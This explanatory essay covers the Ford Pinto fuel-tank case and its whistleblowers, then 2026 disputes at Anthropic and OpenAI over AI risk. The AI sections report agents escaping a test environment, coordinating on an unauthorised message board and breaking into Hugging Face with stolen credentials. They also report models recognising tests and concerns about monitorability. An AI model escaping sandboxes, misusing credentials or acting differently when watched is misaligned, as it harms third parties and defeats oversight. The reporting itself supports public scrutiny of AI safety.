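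Grush and Saunby's memo compared the cost of repairs with what deaths and injuries cost society as a whole, not with what lawsuits would cost Ford. However, in an essay for Belt Magazine, Gaynell Gavin, a writer who once owned a Pinto, describes a memo that weighed repairs against settling with victims. This version is popular because it gives Ford a simple motive, that letting customers die was cheaper than making the tanks safe. The calculation could not have shown this, because it did not estimate Ford's own liability.

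The memo also could not have led to the Pinto's dangerous fuel tank, because Ford had finished the design three years earlier. The jurors who punished Ford in the Grimshaw case never saw the memo, because the trial judge excluded it from evidence.

The memo still does not reflect well on Ford. Ford's own tests had shown fuel leaks at low speed, yet it was using an $11 estimate to argue against a rule on fuel leaks. Dowie accused Ford of lobbying for more than eight years against fuel-system standards, and the memo is evidence for that charge, though not for the more famous one.

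### The 1971 report and the Grimshaw trial

In April 1971 Harold MacDonald, Ford's group vice president for car engineering, chaired a product review meeting where attendees discussed an engineering report on the cost of meeting expected federal standards. The report proposed waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit all Ford's cars with either a rubber bladder or a "flak suit", a shock-absorbing cover for the fuel tank. Either would cost $4 to $8 per car, and the delay would save $20.9 million.

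This document comes much closer than the Grush-Saunby memo to what the legend describes. It covered the Pinto and Ford's own money, and senior managers saw it while the car was on sale. It has limits as evidence too. Ford said the report recommended spending $100 million on safety, and the judges accepted at least that it put the cost of meeting the standards from 1973 to 1976 at that amount. The delay also made no difference to the Pinto in the Grimshaw case, which Ford built in October 1971, well before either date. The report does show that managers knew about a cheap remedy and treated its timing as a financial question.

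On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a Ford Pinto near San Bernardino, California, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger. A faulty carburetor float made the car stall in the middle lane of a freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. According to the victims' evidence, the Galaxie was going 28 to 37 miles an hour at impact. One witness, who saw the collision only in his mirror, thought it was going faster. The Pinto caught fire at once. Gray died a few days later, and Grimshaw survived with severe burns over his whole body.

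After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and Gray's family about $560,000. It also awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which courts impose to punish a defendant and deter others. The judge told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial. Ford appealed the verdict and Grimshaw appealed the reduction, but in May 1981 the appeal court let the reduced award stand.

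Ford argued that it could not have acted with malice, as punitive damages required, because it had not meant to hurt anyone. The judges ruled that malice under California law included conscious disregard of the probability of injuring people. They found substantial evidence that Ford knew from its tests that the tank endangered people in collisions at 20 to 30 miles an hour, that it could have fixed the problem cheaply, and that it put off doing so to save money.

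The law required some weighing of cost against safety. Two weeks before the jurors began deliberating, California's Supreme Court had ruled that a jury could judge a design by comparing its dangers with the cost and practicality of a safer one. A company that made no such comparison would have struggled to defend any design under this test. Ford's comparison counted against it because the fixes were so cheap.

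### Was there a decision to sell an unsafe car?

Drawing on original documents and interviews, the sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999) argue in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* that there never was a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. They describe the Pinto as a routine product of separate departments, each doing its own job within the industry habits and regulations of the time. They fault earlier writers for concentrating on a few decision-makers in one company.

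Their account resembles Vaughan's explanation of Challenger, in which ordinary procedures gradually made damage seem normal. Some of the trial evidence fits their account. Engineers signed off on their components to their supervisors, and the sign-offs continued up the chain to Iacocca. Ford's engineers also had reasons to be cautious about untried designs like the bladder, whose feasibility was disputed at the trial.

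Other evidence fits Lee and Ermann's account less well. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash testing, testified that two senior engineers had complained to him about the fuel system and about managers who would not change the design if it cost money. His successor admitted under questioning that test results had gone up the chain of command. Lee and Ermann are probably right that nobody at Ford deliberately chose to let customers burn. But in April 1971, managers with the power to act met with the costs in front of them and decided when to improve the tank.

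### How many people died

Dowie wrote that "by conservative estimates" Pinto crashes had caused 500 burn deaths among people who would not have been seriously injured without the fire. NHTSA's investigation found 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after a rear-end collision, and Gary Schwartz relied on this figure. After a Ford manager pointed a columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto to Schwartz's article, the columnist published a correction of his own reference to exploding Pintos.

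The figure of 27 may be too low because it covers only cases up to 1977 that NHTSA knew about. But it may also include people who would have died in any car, from the impact or from a fire that a stronger tank would not have prevented.

The accident statistics make 500 very hard to believe. Evidence in the later criminal trial, which the prosecution's lawyers afterward confirmed, put the Pinto's rate of fatal accidents involving any fire at 7.0 a year per million cars on the road. Even if all 3.15 million Pintos had been on the road for the whole seven years before Dowie's article, which greatly exaggerates their number, that rate would imply about 150 fatal accidents with fire, including frontal crashes unrelated to the tank's position.

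Gary Schwartz's comparisons, as *Polishing up the Pinto* reports them, show how much depends on which deaths one counts.

| What the rate measures | Pinto compared with the average for small cars |
|---|---|
| Deaths in all accidents, 1975 | 8.7% lower |
| Deaths in all accidents, 1976 | 4.7% lower |
| Fatal accidents with any fire | 4% lower |
| Deaths in rear-end accidents with fire, 1975–1980 | 22% higher |

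The first three rows support Ford's claim that the Pinto was an ordinary small car. But they are weak evidence about the tank, because fires after rear-end collisions cause only a small share of road deaths, so a car with a dangerous fuel system can still have a good overall record. The Pinto did worse in the last row, which is the relevant one. That comparison is also imperfect, because the small-car group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the rear, and because later Pintos had better protection. Automobile and American Life (2016), a car historian's blog, concludes that the Pinto was not exceptionally safe but was no outlier in a period when drivers accepted far more risk.

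### The recall and the Indiana trial

In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto, but the agency found too little evidence to investigate. NHTSA opened an investigation within days of Dowie's article. For its crash tests it filled the tanks with gasoline instead of the usual nonflammable fluid, and left the striking car's headlights on to provide a spark. Two 1972 Pintos burst into flames. An official defended the method as a realistic worst case, though NHTSA did not recall comparable small cars.

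In June 1978 Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million cars, including Mercury Bobcats, which had essentially the same design as the Pinto. Ford fitted a longer filler pipe, a better seal on the fuel cap and a plastic shield in front of the tank. The shield did the same job as the $2.35 part on the list in the Grimshaw case.

That August, three teenage girls died in Elkhart County, Indiana, when a van hit their 1973 Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. A grand jury charged Ford with reckless homicide, the first such charge against an American company over a defective product. According to Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, Ford failed to get the indictment thrown out but got the trial moved to the small town of Winamac because the company feared that jurors in Elkhart would be prejudiced. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

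The acquittal did not clear the design or contradict the Grimshaw verdict. The prosecution had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Ford had been reckless in carrying out its recall, whereas Grimshaw's lawyers had faced a lower standard of proof and could argue that the design itself was defective.

### Harley Copp: the executive who testified

Copp was the main witness against Ford in the Grimshaw trial. He testified that the company's most senior managers knew the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture at low speed and that inexpensive fixes existed, but approved the car anyway to save money.

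Copp left Ford in 1976, forced into early retirement, he said, because he spoke out about safety. Ford cited unexplained absences and unsatisfactory work. When its lawyers pressed this point in cross-examination, the judge let Copp answer with his record. He had raised safety with Henry Ford II, testified to a Senate committee about the dangers of the Chevrolet Corvair, and helped expose Ford's conduct in its emission-control program, where he alleged that the company had kept two sets of computer printouts, one of them doctored for the government. Ford's attempt to discredit him gave the jurors much more reason to believe him.

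The California Court of Appeal, reading the evidence in the victims' favor, treated as fact that Ford had fired Copp for advocating safety, and held that the jury could consider the firing evidence of Ford's attitude. Ford objected that a firing in 1976 proved nothing about a design from five years earlier. The judges answered that Copp had testified to being outspoken throughout his career.

Grimshaw's lawyers first met Copp in January 1977 and kept his name from Ford until the trial. Ford's lawyers asked the court to make Grimshaw's lawyers identify any "disgruntled" former employee they planned to call, and the judge refused, partly because the request came a month into the trial. There was also evidence that Ford or others might have harassed Copp if his name had come out early. Copp later told Gary Schwartz that he had been a major source for Dowie's article as well.

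Copp's disclosures count as whistleblowing because he was a former insider who told a court and a magazine about a serious danger. By then Ford had been selling Pintos for more than six years, and he no longer risked losing his job there. Documents and his successor confirmed much of his testimony about what the managers knew, but his testimony about their motives is weaker because it depended partly on what colleagues had told him.

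### Frank Camps: the engineer who sued

Frank Camps, a senior design engineer, worked on the Pinto's windshield. Federal rules required windshields to stay in place in a frontal crash, and the Pinto's often came loose. In Alan Westin's collection *Whistle-Blowing!* (1981), Camps said that Ford got the car through by reporting the rare successful tests, and that one of its fixes made the fuel tank more vulnerable by redirecting the force of a crash.

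Camps had taken part in this work. In 1973, after hearing about Pinto fires, he began writing memos to senior managers, arguing that Ford was violating federal safety standards. His performance ratings fell and Ford demoted him. He resigned in 1978 and sued, partly for age discrimination and partly to stop Ford from making him a scapegoat for the car's defects.

Most of this story comes from Camps, who had an obvious interest in distancing himself from tests he had helped run. That interest also makes his case unusual, because his memos both warned Ford and protected him. An engineer who signs off on a doubtful test may later share the blame for it. The memos stayed inside the company for five years, which may be why they are much less famous than the Pinto memo's calculation about rollovers.

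### Dennis Gioia: the recall coordinator who did not object

Dennis Gioia joined Ford in 1972, after studying engineering and business, hoping to change the company from within. He soon became its field recall coordinator. His job was to spot safety problems in field reports and bring them to a small group that voted on whether to recommend a recall.

Gioia received reports of Pintos that had burned after being hit at low speed, and he saw the wreck of one. This disturbed him enough to raise the matter with the recall group. The members, including Gioia, found no pattern that justified a recall and voted against one. The group later reviewed the case with information from the crash tests and reached the same conclusion. Gioia left Ford in 1975 and became a professor of management.

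*Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) explains Gioia's conduct in terms of scripts, the mental routines that guide what people notice and do in familiar situations. A coordinator managing around a hundred recall campaigns can't study every report from scratch, and Gioia's script was to look for problems that happened often and had a clear mechanical cause. Only a few Pintos had burned, and it was easy to assume that people in small cars died when larger ones hit them. The script also left little room for feeling, since a coordinator who reacted strongly to every photograph of a wreck could not have done the job.

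Gioia wrote that before he joined Ford he would have seen an ethical obligation to recall the car, and that he saw one again after he left. While he worked there, he "perceived no strong obligation to recall" it. He owned a Pinto himself, which suggests that he was not hiding a danger he privately recognized.

A script explains why Gioia missed the problem but does not excuse him, and he did not claim that it did. He was also describing his state of mind nearly twenty years later, when he had a theory to illustrate. But the explanation fits the two votes, and it describes a problem that protection from retaliation cannot solve. Copp and Camps knew what they wanted to say, while Gioia had the reports, the job and the authority to raise an alarm but didn't see the case as one that called for it. In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George used the Pinto case to work out when engineers must go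 public, but that question arises only for someone who has already recognized the danger.

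## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He said he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views.

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-4o. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on an interview with him, reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He worked on making models more capable, not on safety, so his objections covered his own work.

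Coxon's timing helped because that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky.

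### What he wrote

Coxon's best-known claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the lines that followed, in which he denied that this was a marketing stunt and wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", although he heard the same people "express fear privately".

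Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He called neither company responsible.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build this kind of AI.

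He also wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. According to The Washington Times (2026), he thought that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American developers to limit their pace more viable, but that the United States was not on track to prevent a global race. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

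### What he had seen and what he expected

Some of this was firsthand, since Coxon could report what colleagues told him in private and how the staff of two companies thought about the risks. In the Axios interview he added that models know when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterwards. But he named no executive who was privately afraid, and he published no documents.

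Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or hiding a defect. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mostly about the race and where he expected it to lead. Four months is also a short time to see how a company behaves under pressure. The best evidence that Anthropic's commitments can weaken was already public, since in February it had abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules.

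Journalists quickly noticed that Coxon had revealed little new information. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believed. In Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, argued that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had disclosed no non-public information about either company's practices. Krietzberg's test is stricter than the usual definition of whistleblowing, which covers a former employee who publicly describes a danger his employer is creating. Moral theories of whistleblowing, however, may judge such a warning differently.

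Forlini wanted emails, screenshots, or at least a project that somebody could shut down. She has a point, because nothing in Coxon's post would let a regulator open a case. Her demand makes sense for a hidden fault, like the soot that Boisjoly photographed at Thiokol. But Coxon was objecting to the companies' competition to build more powerful models, which is public and needs no leaked memo to prove. On the day he posted, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Forlini also conceded that a vague warning might make it easier for other insiders to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove everything first.

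### Hubinger's estimate

Within a day, two Anthropic employees backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend (alignment science), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought the company was making an honest effort, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on the way to one.

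Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear less responsible rivals. He thought developers could nudge AI systems toward better behavior but could not reliably align them. He described the plan, insofar as there is one, as making AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their own successors.

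These statements are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, at least for those who work on safety, but they do not show how common the belief is across either company. The 1,300 signatures show only that many employees wanted a way to slow down.

Hubinger's number also covers the next ten years, while Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade. A 10 percent risk that built up evenly over ten years would reach only a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030. The two statements are compatible, since Coxon wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, but readers who combined them got a more alarming figure than Hubinger had given.

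Nolan compares the estimate with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of it. The survey questions set no deadline, so Hubinger was more pessimistic than the similar figures suggest.

None of these figures is a measurement. The Next Web notes that some serious researchers put the risk far lower, and a few put it at effectively zero. The statisticians who estimated a 13 percent chance of catastrophe for Challenger had data from 23 earlier flights. Hubinger had no comparable record, and outsiders can't check how he reached his number.

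### An employer that agreed with him

Anthropic issued no corporate response at first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then agreed with much of what Coxon had written. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (September 12, 2026), he argued that slowing down for even a year or two, and using the time to advance alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". On CNN he said he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him".

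Anthropic had long been giving the most frightening of Coxon's warnings itself. Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly", a broader category than extinction, at 25 percent. The prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering warned investors that AI might pose "existential risks to humanity". In contrast, Ford and Thiokol never told the public that their products might kill people on a large scale, and BART's managers defended their train control system.

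The remaining dispute was over whether to keep building powerful AI. Anthropic argues that others will build it regardless, so a company that takes the danger seriously should be among the leaders. Marks works there because he hopes his research will make an extinction-level outcome less likely. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals really would continue regardless, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. OpenAI responded that week by calling for mandatory national safety requirements, which would also bind its competitors.

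### What leaving cost him

Coxon resigned, so Anthropic had no chance to fire him. Neither Nolan nor Axios reports any threat, lawsuit or attempt to discredit him. His main loss was financial and voluntary. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares outright, and he left two months short. Investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for the company, so this was a real sacrifice. It also undercut the suspicion that he was advertising Anthropic's technology to raise the price of his shares. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI too.

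Coxon's prospects did not suffer as Blankenzee's did after BART. He told WIRED that he might write independent commentary on AI, or work for an auditing agency or another third-party body that oversees it. Gizmodo's writer thought Coxon had more choices than a week earlier.

### The charge of alarmism

The computer scientist Cal Newport was among the critics who thought the warning exaggerated. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he rejected the idea that AI agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own and threaten human existence, because he considered their abilities too uneven. He thought the danger came from a narrow class of agents that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running for days without supervision. He argued that companies could stop building these agents with almost no loss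 of revenue.

Newport's account fits the summer's break-ins well. It is less convincing as a limit on what AI will be able to do, since Coxon's prediction was about future systems and current ones were improving quickly. Newport also accused the companies of disregarding public safety and thought Congress should perhaps act. He and Coxon disagreed about extinction, but both wanted the developers to stop racing.

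Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, instead faulted Amodei, accusing him in an October 5 letter of an "alarmist approach", *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports. The letter cited Coxon and quoted Hubinger. Moreno wrote that he could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that his product could "ultimately lead to their extinction". He wanted Amodei to explain how the technology could defend the country against the threats he described.

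Moreno identified a real tension in Anthropic's position. But a company selling shares has to disclose the risks it knows about, and one whose leaders believe there is a risk of extinction could hardly leave it out. If the warnings were mistaken, the right response would be to show why, but Moreno's letter mainly objected to their effect on the public.

### Congress

Reuters, in a report carried as BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), found the reaction in Washington broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff. Most of the lawmakers who called for new rules were Democrats, but several Republicans joined them. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists some of the proposals:

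- Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut a system down.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

The proposal with the most powerful sponsors was in progress before Coxon's post, though the post may have given it more attention. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about AI's "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", but did not say when it would be made public.

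House leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before a six-week election recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

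### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon next took his warning to the New York City Council, where he testified on October 5, the day Moreno sent his letter, with Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, had invited them. She also encouraged other current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially, and said that whistleblowers deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

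Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives, the first three after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The former insiders told the Council that humanity might lose control of AI. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four companies could not quantify the worst-case risk. Hubinger had published a personal estimate four weeks earlier, but his employer had not adopted it.

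The Council was considering several AI bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes one, sponsored by Menin, that would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines and penalties recovered. Coxon had not reported a violation, so such a law would not have paid him.

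## Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, systems that can work on a task for a long time without supervision, had broken into Hugging Face. The agents escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task from Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

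The attack contributed to Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two safety researchers who had helped investigate the attack, along with their colleague Jasmine Wang. The three believe OpenAI punished them for putting safety first, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate the attack independently. METR staff members Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorized.

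The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13, according to the opening of their report, which the blog beSpacific reprinted. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

Six days is a short time to investigate an attack like this, and many people in AI safety wanted outside evaluators to have much more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives one reason: until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic said it would do something similar.

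### Who the three were

Unlike Coxon, all three worked on safety. Korbak, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, joined OpenAI to study the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful, and they call a model monitorable if the method works. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation.

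Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. At OpenAI he also worked on monitorability, including an effort to get several companies to commit to preserving it.

Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. The three researchers credit her with coining the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. The July letter from AI company employees used the term, and 394 of its signers worked at OpenAI.

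### The researchers' account

Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI gave them its reasons orally; as at BART, the employer put no reasons in writing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, then a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He understood that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but nobody told him which communications were at fault. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

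The open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives the fullest version of their story. They argue that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. They write that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood and kept in close touch with the investigators because the work depended on trust.

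Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply that he had leaked trade secrets. He denies sharing any. According to the letter, he worked on the cross-company commitments in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

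Wang's case was different. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outside organizations. She replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that the IT department had not removed it, although she had asked it to when she no longer needed the access. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

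The three also deny rumors that they leaked the story that The Information, a technology news site, published on September 1 about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work on limits that several companies could accept. They had also heard a rumor that someone had shared a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

### OpenAI's account

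When The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says the three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

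On October 9 OpenAI publicly replied to the letter. It wrote that an investigation had found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called their conduct a breach of trust.

An AI developer has good reasons to enforce such policies. Its staff know trade secrets and security weaknesses that rivals or attackers could use, and someone whose job involves talking to outsiders may come to feel that he can decide alone what to tell them. OpenAI may also have had reason not to publish details, since a full explanation could reveal the information it wanted to protect. But it could have explained itself to the three people it fired. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them, and predicted that it would not because, he said, the firings were "pretextual".

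### What neither side has shown

The three do not deny the basic facts behind the accusations. Korbak and Balesni talked extensively with people outside OpenAI, and Wang opened an email not meant for her. The dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI's rules allowed what they did.

OpenAI calls those rules clear, while the researchers describe them as unfinished. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general policy on confidential information without having decided what its staff may tell an investigator it has invited in. Publishing the policies with their dates would settle much of the argument, but neither side has done so.

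OpenAI had also not disclosed by October 9 what information the researchers mishandled or who received it, so outsiders cannot tell a serious leak from a technical violation. The researchers published no messages in which a manager approved what they shared, and did not name the board members and executives who they say knew about Balesni's work. METR presumably knows what Korbak told its investigators, but declined to comment on the firings to NPR.

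OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile. Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to its staff's communication with METR. But in NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI said the misconduct "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem. That gives some support to Korbak's account of his exit meeting.

Motive is harder to establish than a breach of the rules. Even if all three broke a policy, OpenAI might have fired them, instead of warning them, because they had become inconvenient. To show this, the researchers would need evidence such as colleagues who had done the same things and kept their jobs. They write that they worked within the norms of the time but give no examples of colleagues whom OpenAI treated differently. The firings came about a month after METR published its report, which makes a connection possible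 but doesn't prove one.

### The open letter

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They posted it publicly on October 8.

Korbak and colleagues mainly argued that the firings had a chilling effect. They wrote that OpenAI's staff had been able to disagree openly and consult outside safety organizations, and that former colleagues were now afraid to do either. They added that if conduct that seemed normal a month earlier could get someone fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

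Wang added that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT and had raised child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) and KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

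The letter offers little direct evidence of fear among OpenAI's staff, since it quotes no current employee and describes no concern that someone withheld. The claim is still plausible, whoever is right about the firings. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones will have fewer conversations. If OpenAI's reasons were good, publishing a clear rule on how employees may work with outside safety organizations, as the three researchers asked, would reduce the problem.

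They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and not to use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. They asked OpenAI and other developers not to make models any harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring. OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

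In an internal memo on October 7, a research leader whom NPR does not name told OpenAI staff that the company "strongly" agreed with its critics' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company's public statement two days later repeated that it agreed and was still committed to outside evaluators. The argument was therefore more about whether OpenAI would follow the recommendations than about their merits.

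Whether the three count as whistleblowers depends on which of their actions one considers. Korbak says his talks with METR were part of his job, which would mean they did not bypass the chain of command. Even if OpenAI is right that he exceeded his authority, that alone would not make him a whistleblower, because nobody has shown that he disclosed a serious wrong. The open letter comes closer to whistleblowing, because in it former employees publicly described a danger they thought their employer was creating. How the law treats disclosures to an outside evaluator is a separate question.

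### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The researchers feared that OpenAI would cut off METR, but it did not. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR and three other organizations on November 16. Embedded assessors work inside a developer, with access to some of its internal models and records. The table summarizes the plans that OpenAI and the assessors described.

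| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehavior by models during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
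| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the pilot's terms in the most detail. The nonprofit can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

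Transluce also negotiated some protections. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will give its complete, unredacted findings, some of which the public may not see, to the Safety and Security Committee, which the three had addressed in their letter. It can also take disputes to the committee. Transluce accepts that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

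Korbak thought the agreements showed OpenAI retreating from Altman's September pledge, which he calls "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back" in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

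The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was more positive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

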